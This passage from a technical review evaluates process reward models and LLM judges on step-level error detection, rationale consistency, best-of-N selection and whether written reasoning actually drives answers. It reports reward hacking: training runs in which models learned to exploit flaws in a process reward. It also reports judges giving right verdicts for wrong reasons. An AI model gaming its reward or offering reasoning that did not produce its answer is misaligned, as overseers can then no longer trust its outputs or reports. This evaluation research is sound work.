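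Many reward models scored poorly on PRMBench because they labeled almost every step as correct. ReasonEval-7B correctly classified 95.5% of sound steps but only 21.2% of flawed ones.

### Scores in 2026

*LSR-Ben* tested trained reward models and general models prompted to act as judges on ProcessBench and on its own set of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The table gives average F1 scores, with extended reasoning switched on for the judges. The figures for GPRM-14B and the unsupervised model come from their developers.

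| Model | Type | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Judge | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Judge | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Judge | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained on mathematics | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | Trained on mathematics | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| GPRM-14B | Trained on mathematics | 75.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | Trained partly on planning puzzles | 73.6 | 28.8 |
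| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained on mathematics | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | Trained on several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Unsupervised model (14B) | No step or answer labels | 48.4 | – |

In mathematics, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores within seven points of the best judge and costs far less to run. The unsupervised model scores much lower, but it beat the 37 its starting model scored when judging chains one at a time. In the September 2026 experiments of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a reward model trained on automatically generated step labels had a very low F1, and one trained with large-scale step supervision had the strongest overall result.

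Newer judges do not always score higher. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues measured 87.9 for o1-mini, higher than any figure in the table. Differences in prompts may explain this, or the newer judges may apply a stricter standard than the annotators. GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning off, flagged a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of the flawed LSR-Ben solutions. Some of these flags could mark real gaps that the annotators let pass.

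GPRM-14B scored 74.6 on PRMBench, the highest of the models compared in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). An earlier generative reward model, GenPRM-7B, scored 67.4. To judge a step, GPRM uses the steps that follow it and its own verdicts on earlier steps. When tested without the later steps, it misplaced the first error 37.6% of the time, compared with 15.7% with them. Without the later steps, a model is likely to mark a detour as an error even when the reasoning recovers from it.

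### Results outside mathematics

Every model scores worse on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, but the scores of the reward models trained on mathematics fall the most. Part of the drop may be due to the length of the solutions, which average 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench. Each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a reward model wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, it will accept 81% of error-free solutions with 7 steps but only 65% of those with 14. Length does not explain why the judges' scores fall so much less on the same solutions.

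The two groups also make different mistakes. In flawed solutions, the four best reward models missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.6% for the four best judges without extended reasoning. The judges somewhat more often flagged a correct step before the first error (28.6% versus 22.7%). Reward models had the most trouble with knowledge errors, missing 67.2% of them. Models trained on mathematical solutions have had little opportunity to learn facts about other subjects, such as biology.

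Training on other subjects helps, but unevenly. VersaPRM scored 44.3 in biology, well above the 33.6 of the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, but did worse in physics, chemistry and computer science. A model whose training data included planning puzzles scored 2.3 points higher on LSR-Ben than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The puzzles may have helped slightly, but other differences in training could also explain the gap.

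Specialized training can produce a larger gain. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a reward model trained to find errors in laboratory protocols. On the paper's own test set, the model's average precision for flawed steps was 84.2%, compared with 35.1% for VersaPRM. Average precision is high when flawed steps rank above sound ones, and it also depends on how common errors are. The model's advantage over an outcome reward model was much smaller when judging whole protocols (93.5% versus 91.8%). Step labels evidently helped the model locate errors but did little to help it separate good protocols from bad ones.

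### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can prefer the better of two responses for a bad reason, such as its formatting. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how often a judge's reasons match those of human experts. They start from a data set in which experts compared two responses and explained their preference. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the character limit". The judge gives a verdict and its five most important reasons, and another model matches those reasons to the experts' points. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague reason cannot earn credit for several. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the experts' points that the judge's reasons match.

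In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly prefer response B. o3 finds three of the experts' four points, including that response A is too long and never names the game. o3-mini finds none of them. It praises B's emoji and labels and criticizes A for not mentioning the character limit, without checking whether A meets it.

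This difference held across the data set. The two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. A model loses credit for every reason the experts gave that it leaves out, and gets none for a valid reason they didn't mention, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong.

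Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO. They rewarded one version only for reaching the right verdict. For the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for how well its reasons matched the human ones. The table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on two judging benchmarks, and its rationale consistency before and after training.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
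|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, but fell to almost zero when the judge was rewarded for both verdicts and reasons. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

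The large gain in rationale consistency on general tasks is unsurprising, since the training reward was close to that measure. On creative writing, which had different annotators, it rose by only 0.014 over the untrained model. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the method works, but they do not extend to every subject. For this model, accuracy on JudgeBench's programming questions rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but the two versions scored about the same in mathematics, with 95.9% and 95.5% on RM-Bench and 82.1% each on JudgeBench.

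The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its real aims during training, which these experiments don't examine. The measure covers only a judge's stated reasons, which may not be the ones that determined its verdict.

### Benchmark scores and the choice of answers

There is only weak evidence that reward models that find errors well are also good at choosing answers, although they should be. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from different sources and used each model to pick one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The last column is an average over seven benchmarks.

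| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels had by far the best F1, but it was slightly worse at choosing answers than two of the other three. Majority voting reached 66.2% accuracy, better than all four reward models, and a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%.

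Gadetsky and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested more reward models on solutions written by the same model. The next table shows the accuracies they reported, averaged over three benchmarks, alongside published ProcessBench scores.

| Reward model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 60.4% |
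| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 60.8% |
| Unsupervised model | 48.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 60.6% |

The F1 scores differ by 47 points, but the accuracies differ by less than one point, even though a perfect selector would have reached 69.1% accuracy. Implicit reward models also fell in this range.

PRMBench scores were no better at predicting how accurately reward models choose solutions. Song and colleagues had seven reward models choose among eight solutions by QwQ, an early reasoning model, and the models' accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.05 with their PRMBench scores. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Majority voting was also suspiciously inaccurate in that experiment, at 56.1% compared with 73% to 75% for the reward models, so there may have been a problem with how the votes were counted.

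The mismatch arises partly because best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer. Between chains B and C, a faithful process reward model scores C higher because it has three sound steps, whether the step scores are combined by minimum or by product. Choosing C is then marked wrong, while B would have been marked correct because its invalid step happens to give the right answer. A less accurate reward model that only detects plausible answers could choose B and do better.

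The tasks also require different kinds of comparison. On ProcessBench, a reward model has to compare each step with a threshold that applies to many questions, and it gets no credit for flagging a flawed solution at the wrong step. To choose an answer, it only has to score a correct chain above the incorrect ones for the same question.

Selection has less room to improve a strong model's accuracy, because the model's chains for a question more often agree and its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. Gadetsky and colleagues raised the average accuracy of the weak Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 14.6% with one sample to 31.7% with 256, up to 6.9 points better than a majority vote. The benefit was smaller for larger models, and using the reward model to guide the search step by step lowered accuracy.

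Reward models that are equally good at choosing among answers can produce very different results when used for training. Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised reward model with one trained on the same reasoning chains with human step labels. Their best-of-8 accuracies were 60.1% and 60.0%, respectively. But when the labelled version supplied the reward for reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed within 50 updates because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. With the unsupervised version, training finished, and average accuracy was about 1.7 points higher than with a reward for correct answers. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did eventually learn to exploit the unsupervised reward. The researchers have not established why the unsupervised reward was harder to exploit.

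## Does separation reflect the quality of the reasoning?

Many researchers treat a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones as a measure of how good the reasoning is. Purohit and colleagues, for example, score steps on the assumption that reliable output should have a relatively high log-probability. The inference from separation to quality rests on four premises:

1. The score is higher for chains with right answers than for chains with wrong ones.
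2. Chains with right answers are more likely to contain valid reasoning.
3. No surface property, such as length, explains the ranking.
4. The score falls when someone breaks the reasoning and changes little else about the chain.

Many scores separate right from wrong answers at least modestly, and right answers usually come with better reasoning, apart from lucky guesses. Length could still plausibly explain the separation for some scores. But even a score that met the first three premises might not measure validity. Suppose a model half-remembers a published solution to a problem. Chains that follow the solution will be confident, valid and right, and chains that depart from it will be none of these. The score then separates the two groups because it measures how familiar the text is to the model. To find out whether the score also responds to validity, researchers have to introduce errors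 into the reasoning and check whether the score changes.

### Disrupting chains before scoring them

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried this with self-certainty, mean log-likelihood and negative entropy. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini each wrote ten chains per question for five benchmarks. Two were mathematics sets, MATH-500 and GSM8K. The other three were multiple-choice: GPQA-Diamond, the logic questions of LogiQA, and AR-LSAT, which has puzzles from the law-school admission test. Each score picked one chain per question, and the researchers then repeated the selection with one of five disruptions:

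- *Masking* hides all earlier steps while the model scores a step. A stronger version also hides the question.
- *Shuffling* puts the steps in random order.
- *Paraphrasing* has GPT-4o-mini reword each step separately.
- *Truncating* keeps only the beginning of the chain.
- *A small scorer*, Qwen2.5-0.5B, computes the score instead of the model that wrote the chain.

For mean log-likelihood, masking replaces the probability of a token given everything before it with

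$$\pi(y_t\mid x,\ \text{earlier tokens of the same step}).$$

The disruptions affect only the score. The chosen chain keeps its original answer, so accuracy changes only when a disruption changes which chain is chosen. The table averages accuracy over the three models and five benchmarks.

| Score | Original chains | Shuffled steps | Small scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 58.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
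| Mean log-likelihood | 57.3% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| Negative entropy | 57.0% | 55.5% | 55.9% |

No disruption in the table causes a drop of more than 2.4 percentage points. Kim and Kim also report small effects from masking, but the paper's figures for it contradict one another. They tested paraphrasing and truncating only with Qwen on MATH-500, and neither made much difference. They conclude that the scores mainly reflect local fluency and how likely the text was to begin with, and are largely insensitive to logical structure.

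### Where accuracy had room to fall

An average over these benchmarks is a poor test because on many of them the score could not have lost much. If a score picks barely better than random choice, or if nearly all the chains are right, destroying the score hardly lowers the accuracy of its picks. Splitting the self-certainty results by model and question type shows how much this matters.

| Models and questions | Original chains | Shuffled steps | Small scorer |
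|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 97.1% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 74.4% | 73.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama and Phi, mathematics | 68.3% | 64.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama and Phi, multiple choice | 31.4% | 31.2% | 30.9% |

On the multiple-choice questions, Llama and Phi scored not far above the 23% expected from blind guessing. Llama scored 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, so shuffling could hardly have lowered its accuracy. Qwen had the opposite problem in mathematics, where self-certainty already picked a right answer 97% of the time. The paraphrasing and truncating tests were run under these same conditions, so they provide very little evidence.

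Accuracy had the most room to fall for Llama and Phi in mathematics, where shuffling lowered it by 4.3 points overall. It fell in all twelve combinations of these two models, the two mathematics benchmarks and the three scores, by 1.2 to 6.4 points.

In Kim and Kim's test, shuffling lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.0 points. The share of self-certainty's benefit this represents depends on the accuracy of random choice. Kang and colleagues had earlier found that picking the most certain of 64 chains from the same Llama model beat taking the first usable answer by 7.6 points on fairly hard MATH problems. If self-certainty helped about as much in Kim and Kim's test, shuffling removed most of the benefit. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different problems and numbers of chains, but it weighs against the conclusion that order hardly matters.

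The small scorer's results are harder to interpret. Kim and Kim chose a model with half a billion parameters because it struggles to check long arguments, so if it still ranks the chains correctly, they reason, the ranking must rest on something simpler. But a small model can notice some errors, such as a multiplication mistake, and those errors may decide many of these questions. Where accuracy fell, as for Qwen on AR-LSAT (from 85.7% to 75.2%), the cause could be the small model's weaker reasoning. It could also be that the small model did not write the chains, so its probabilities no longer reflect how sure the model that wrote them was.

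### What shuffling leaves intact

Even a large drop in every score can leave the selection unchanged. If shuffling lowers two chains' self-certainty scores from 12 and 10 to 8 and 6, the first chain is still selected. Selection accuracy depends on how the scores rank different chains, while the premise is about how one chain's score changes when its reasoning breaks. A direct test would compare each chain with its own broken version and report how often the original scores higher.

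Shuffling is also a mild way to break reasoning, since it moves the steps without making any of them false. In the earlier problem, where *a* and *b* add up to 36, a solution might state that *b* = *ka*, that *a*(1 + *k*) = 36, that 1 + *k* is at least 2, and that *a* is therefore at most 18. All four statements are true in any order. Shuffling doesn't correct false steps either, such as the one in chain C that halves 2/8 and gets 1/5. A score that detects false statements would therefore rank shuffled chains much as it ranks the originals.

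Shuffling destroys global validity but leaves most of the local coherence. If a ranking holds after shuffling, the score probably doesn't depend much on the order of the argument. It may still depend on whether the individual steps are right, which is the main difference between good and bad chains for many mathematical problems. Kim and Kim did not test this, which would require replacing a sound step with a false one of the same length and style.

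### A score for dependence between steps

Kim and Kim propose a *contrastive causality metric* that is meant to keep the part of a score that depends on earlier reasoning and discount the rest. If $R$ is the ordinary score and $\widehat R$ is the same score computed with masking, the metric is

$$R_{\text{causal}}=R-\alpha\,\widehat R,$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 0.5. Suppose the step "so *a* = 36/2 = 18" has a mean log-likelihood of −0.2 in context and −2.0 on its own. Its contrastive score is −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8. A stock phrase such as "let us check the result" might have −0.3 in context and −0.4 on its own, for a score of −0.1. The metric favours the step that the context made predictable.

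The paper's results for the three models do not support its claim that this improves on self-certainty. The version below hides both the question and the earlier steps when it computes $\widehat R$.

| Model | Self-certainty ($\alpha=0$) | Contrastive, $\alpha=0.5$ | Contrastive, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.2% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
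| Average | 58.6% | 57.9% | 57.6% |

Accuracy falls slightly as $\alpha$ increases, whereas it should rise if dependence between steps carried the information about quality and fluency were noise. But even setting $\alpha$ to 1, which subtracts the masked score completely, makes selection only one point worse. The part of the score that depends on context must therefore rank chains nearly as well as the whole score does, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the scores capture only local fluency. Without the accuracy of random choice, we can't tell whether either one ranks chains well.

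Even with better tuning, the idea would still be limited, because a step can depend heavily on earlier steps and still be wrong. For example, the steps are strongly linked in a chain that sets up the wrong equation and then solves it correctly, and in one that copies a wrong intermediate result into its last line.

### Reward models with the question removed or changed

Reward models learn from labels, so they have a better chance of responding to validity than likelihood does. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models depend on the question. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct generated 32 solutions per question, and a process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, scored them before and after various edits. The researchers recorded the absolute change in score.

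Deleting the question changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Deleting parts of the solution also had large effects, particularly when only the final answer remained.

The order of the solutions showed a similar pattern. The researchers took sets of 4 to 32 solutions from a larger Qwen model and measured the rank correlation between their order before and after each edit. The correlation was highest when they deleted the question, and it rose with the number of solutions. It was noticeably lower when they swapped the questions and much lower when they deleted the first half of each solution.

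They then used the edited inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork model selected from 16 solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The other two reward models, both with 8 billion parameters, selected from eight solutions generated by the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
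|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question, second half of solution | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question, first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution, another question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on consistency and completeness, and not really on whether they solve the problem. Their main evidence is that deleting the question has little effect on the scores.

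That effect is small for the Skywork model partly because selection gained only about two points to begin with. For the Llama outcome model, selection gained 10.4 points, and deleting the question removed 3.0 of them, or nearly 30%.

A reward model can also grade solutions accurately without seeing the question, because solutions often restate it. A GSM8K solution that begins "Alice bought 3,600 acorns for $54,000, so each cost…" contains nearly everything a grader needs. A teacher who saw only that text could check the division and would usually give the right mark. But the teacher would not notice if a solution misread the question and made no other mistake, such as correctly simplifying 16/46 when the question asked for 16/64. An average over all solutions mostly hides these misreadings, so a separate test on them would show how much a reward model uses the question.

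The other edits count against the paper's conclusion. If the edited question mentions 400 acorns and the solution still uses 3,600, the solution no longer answers the question, and a good reward model should change its score. Swapping the questions eliminated the benefit of selection for both Llama reward models, so they evidently compare the solution with the question when the question is provided. A correct solution has to be consistent with its question, so a model that checks this is partly verifying the solution. The experiment doesn't show whether it also checks the inferences inside the solution, because none of the edits replaced a sound inference with an unsound one.

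Results vary considerably between reward models. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that two process reward models ignored changes of style but detected broken logic inconsistently. One reliably penalized swapped questions, while the other mostly missed them.

### The answer line as a confound

Editing a chain can also make an unimportant step look important. In a *corruption experiment*, researchers replace some steps with errors, give the chain back to the model and record whether its final answer changes. They take a large drop in accuracy to mean that those steps mattered. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that such experiments often detect where the chain states its answer.

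Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line like "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third had no effect. When he removed the answer line first, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model mostly copies the answer from the last line, so someone who ran only the usual experiment, with that line included, would wrongly conclude that the model does most of its reasoning at the end.

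Garcia then combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer after reading the chain.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Wrong steps hardly affected the models' performance when the answer line was right, but a wrong answer line hurt it badly even after correct steps. When the answer line was wrong, the models still did much better after correct steps than after wrong ones. The position of the answer line also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, and 2% of the time when it came before the question.

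The models could use the reasoning steps when there was no answer line. In that setting, Qwen2.5-3B solved 58% of a set of problems from the steps alone, compared with 6% from the question alone. It also seems to reach the answer gradually when it writes its own chains. When Garcia stopped it after the first step and asked for an answer, it correctly answered fewer than 4% of the problems it would eventually get right.

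The confound shrinks in larger models. In tests with correct steps and a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14B) 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. The tests differed somewhat in wording, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B are also less clear than those for the smaller model, because Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half its accuracy when a neutral sentence replaced the answer line, even before any corruption.

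Garcia recommends first checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, then recording where the chain states its answer and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. These checks would also improve experiments on scores, though the stated answer affects some scores more than others. An answer line of ten tokens has almost no weight in an average over a chain of 2,000 tokens. It matters far more for answer probability, which can be close to 1 because the chain has just stated the answer. It may also matter for a reward model whose score is taken from the last step, which is how Xu and colleagues used theirs. When they kept only the first half of each solution, they removed both the stated answer and the later reasoning, so either could explain the loss in accuracy.

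### Whether the model used the reasoning it wrote

The quality of the reasoning can mean the validity of the written steps or the quality of the process that produced the answer. A model that has memorized that 16/64 is 1/4 can still write out the step of dividing both numbers by 16. That chain is valid and should be labeled correct, but it is little evidence of how the model got the answer. To conclude from a high-scoring chain that a model reasons well, researchers also need evidence that the answer depended on the chain.

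*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures this with the truncation test described earlier, forcing an answer after each token of the reasoning. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens. The *causal importance of reasoning* is

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

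where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have a divergence of 0.37. A chain scores near 0 if the model had settled on its answer from the start.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for right answers lowered the causal importance of its reasoning on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Causal importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A version trained to answer directly, without reasoning, was at least as accurate on tasks where the reasoning chains ended up both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to use. On the remaining tasks, the version that reasoned was 18 percentage points more accurate on average. So the model learned to use its reasoning mainly where reasoning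 helped, and the reward for right answers provided no incentive to use it elsewhere.

The problem is fairly easy to correct. On eight tasks with especially low values, the researchers trained the model to imitate reasoning written by o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised it, without lowering accuracy. The researchers also tried rewarding *sufficiency*, which is whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also has the question. A model could cheat on this measure by copying the question into its reasoning, but sufficiency still improved when the researchers removed every paraphrase of the question.

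As with the earlier truncation tests, a high value is weaker evidence than a low one. A model that just copies its answer from the last line would also get a high value, whereas a value near zero means the model could already give its answer before writing the reasoning.

### Three positions on what the scores measure

A developer who wants more right answers can use any score that ranks them first, whatever the score responds to, as long as the chains resemble those on which the developer tested it. Kim and Kim's results are consistent with this, since a scorer with half a billion parameters lost only 2.4 points of accuracy and needs much less compute. Good ranking is not enough when the score becomes a training reward, because the model then learns to produce whatever raises the score, as in the training run of Gadetsky and colleagues that collapsed.

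A second view is that the scores contain a weak but real signal of validity. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Filtered Reasoning Score* by checking whether a model's most confident chains are also its best reasoned. They sampled 16 chains per question from nine models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They measured confidence as the average probability of the least probable tenth of each chain's tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual grounding, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings.

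| Model | Rating, most confident 50% of chains | Rating, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 |

For the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning higher in more confident chains. But it was given the correct answer, and the researchers pooled chains from all questions, so ratings may have risen partly because the more confident chains answered easier questions and were right more often. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident chains received a low rating, although they had right answers slightly more often than those of the larger DeepSeek model (79.3% versus 77.1%). Many of them consisted of a short solution followed by degenerate text. The solution may have been valid, in which case the low rating partly reflects the text after it.

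*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) offers some support at the level of single tokens. It derives an uncertainty score for each token by slightly changing the vectors that represent a model's input. In one faulty solution, the score identified the word at which the reasoning began to go wrong. In another, the first wrong token scored higher than its neighbours, but several harmless tokens elsewhere scored higher still. Because these cases were selected, they show that such a signal can exist but not how often it does.

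The third position is that the scores measure fluency and familiarity. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has the clearest evidence that familiarity alone can change likelihood substantially. It used a language model to compute the likelihood of faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which averaged 0.11 for steps written by students and 0.33 for steps written by language models. All the steps were wrong, so validity cannot explain the threefold difference. The students may have made stranger mistakes, but that would also make their steps less familiar. In best-of-N selection, however, all the chains come from one model, so they probably differ much less in familiarity.

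The evidence suggests that the scores measure more than fluency. Shuffling a solution's steps preserves the fluency of each step, but it still lowered the accuracy of Llama and Phi in mathematics under all three scores. Its effect on Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy was mixed. Swapping the question doesn't change the solution's fluency, but it made two reward models useless for selection.

A looser version is harder to reject, because familiarity and validity can go together. If a model's training data contains far more valid steps than invalid ones, valid steps will be more familiar to it, and a score that measures familiarity will correlate with validity. The two explanations predict different results only where a familiar approach is wrong or a valid one is unusual. In those cases, a score that measures familiarity should be higher for the wrong chains, which may be why filtering by confidence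 lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B in one of Fu and colleagues' tests.
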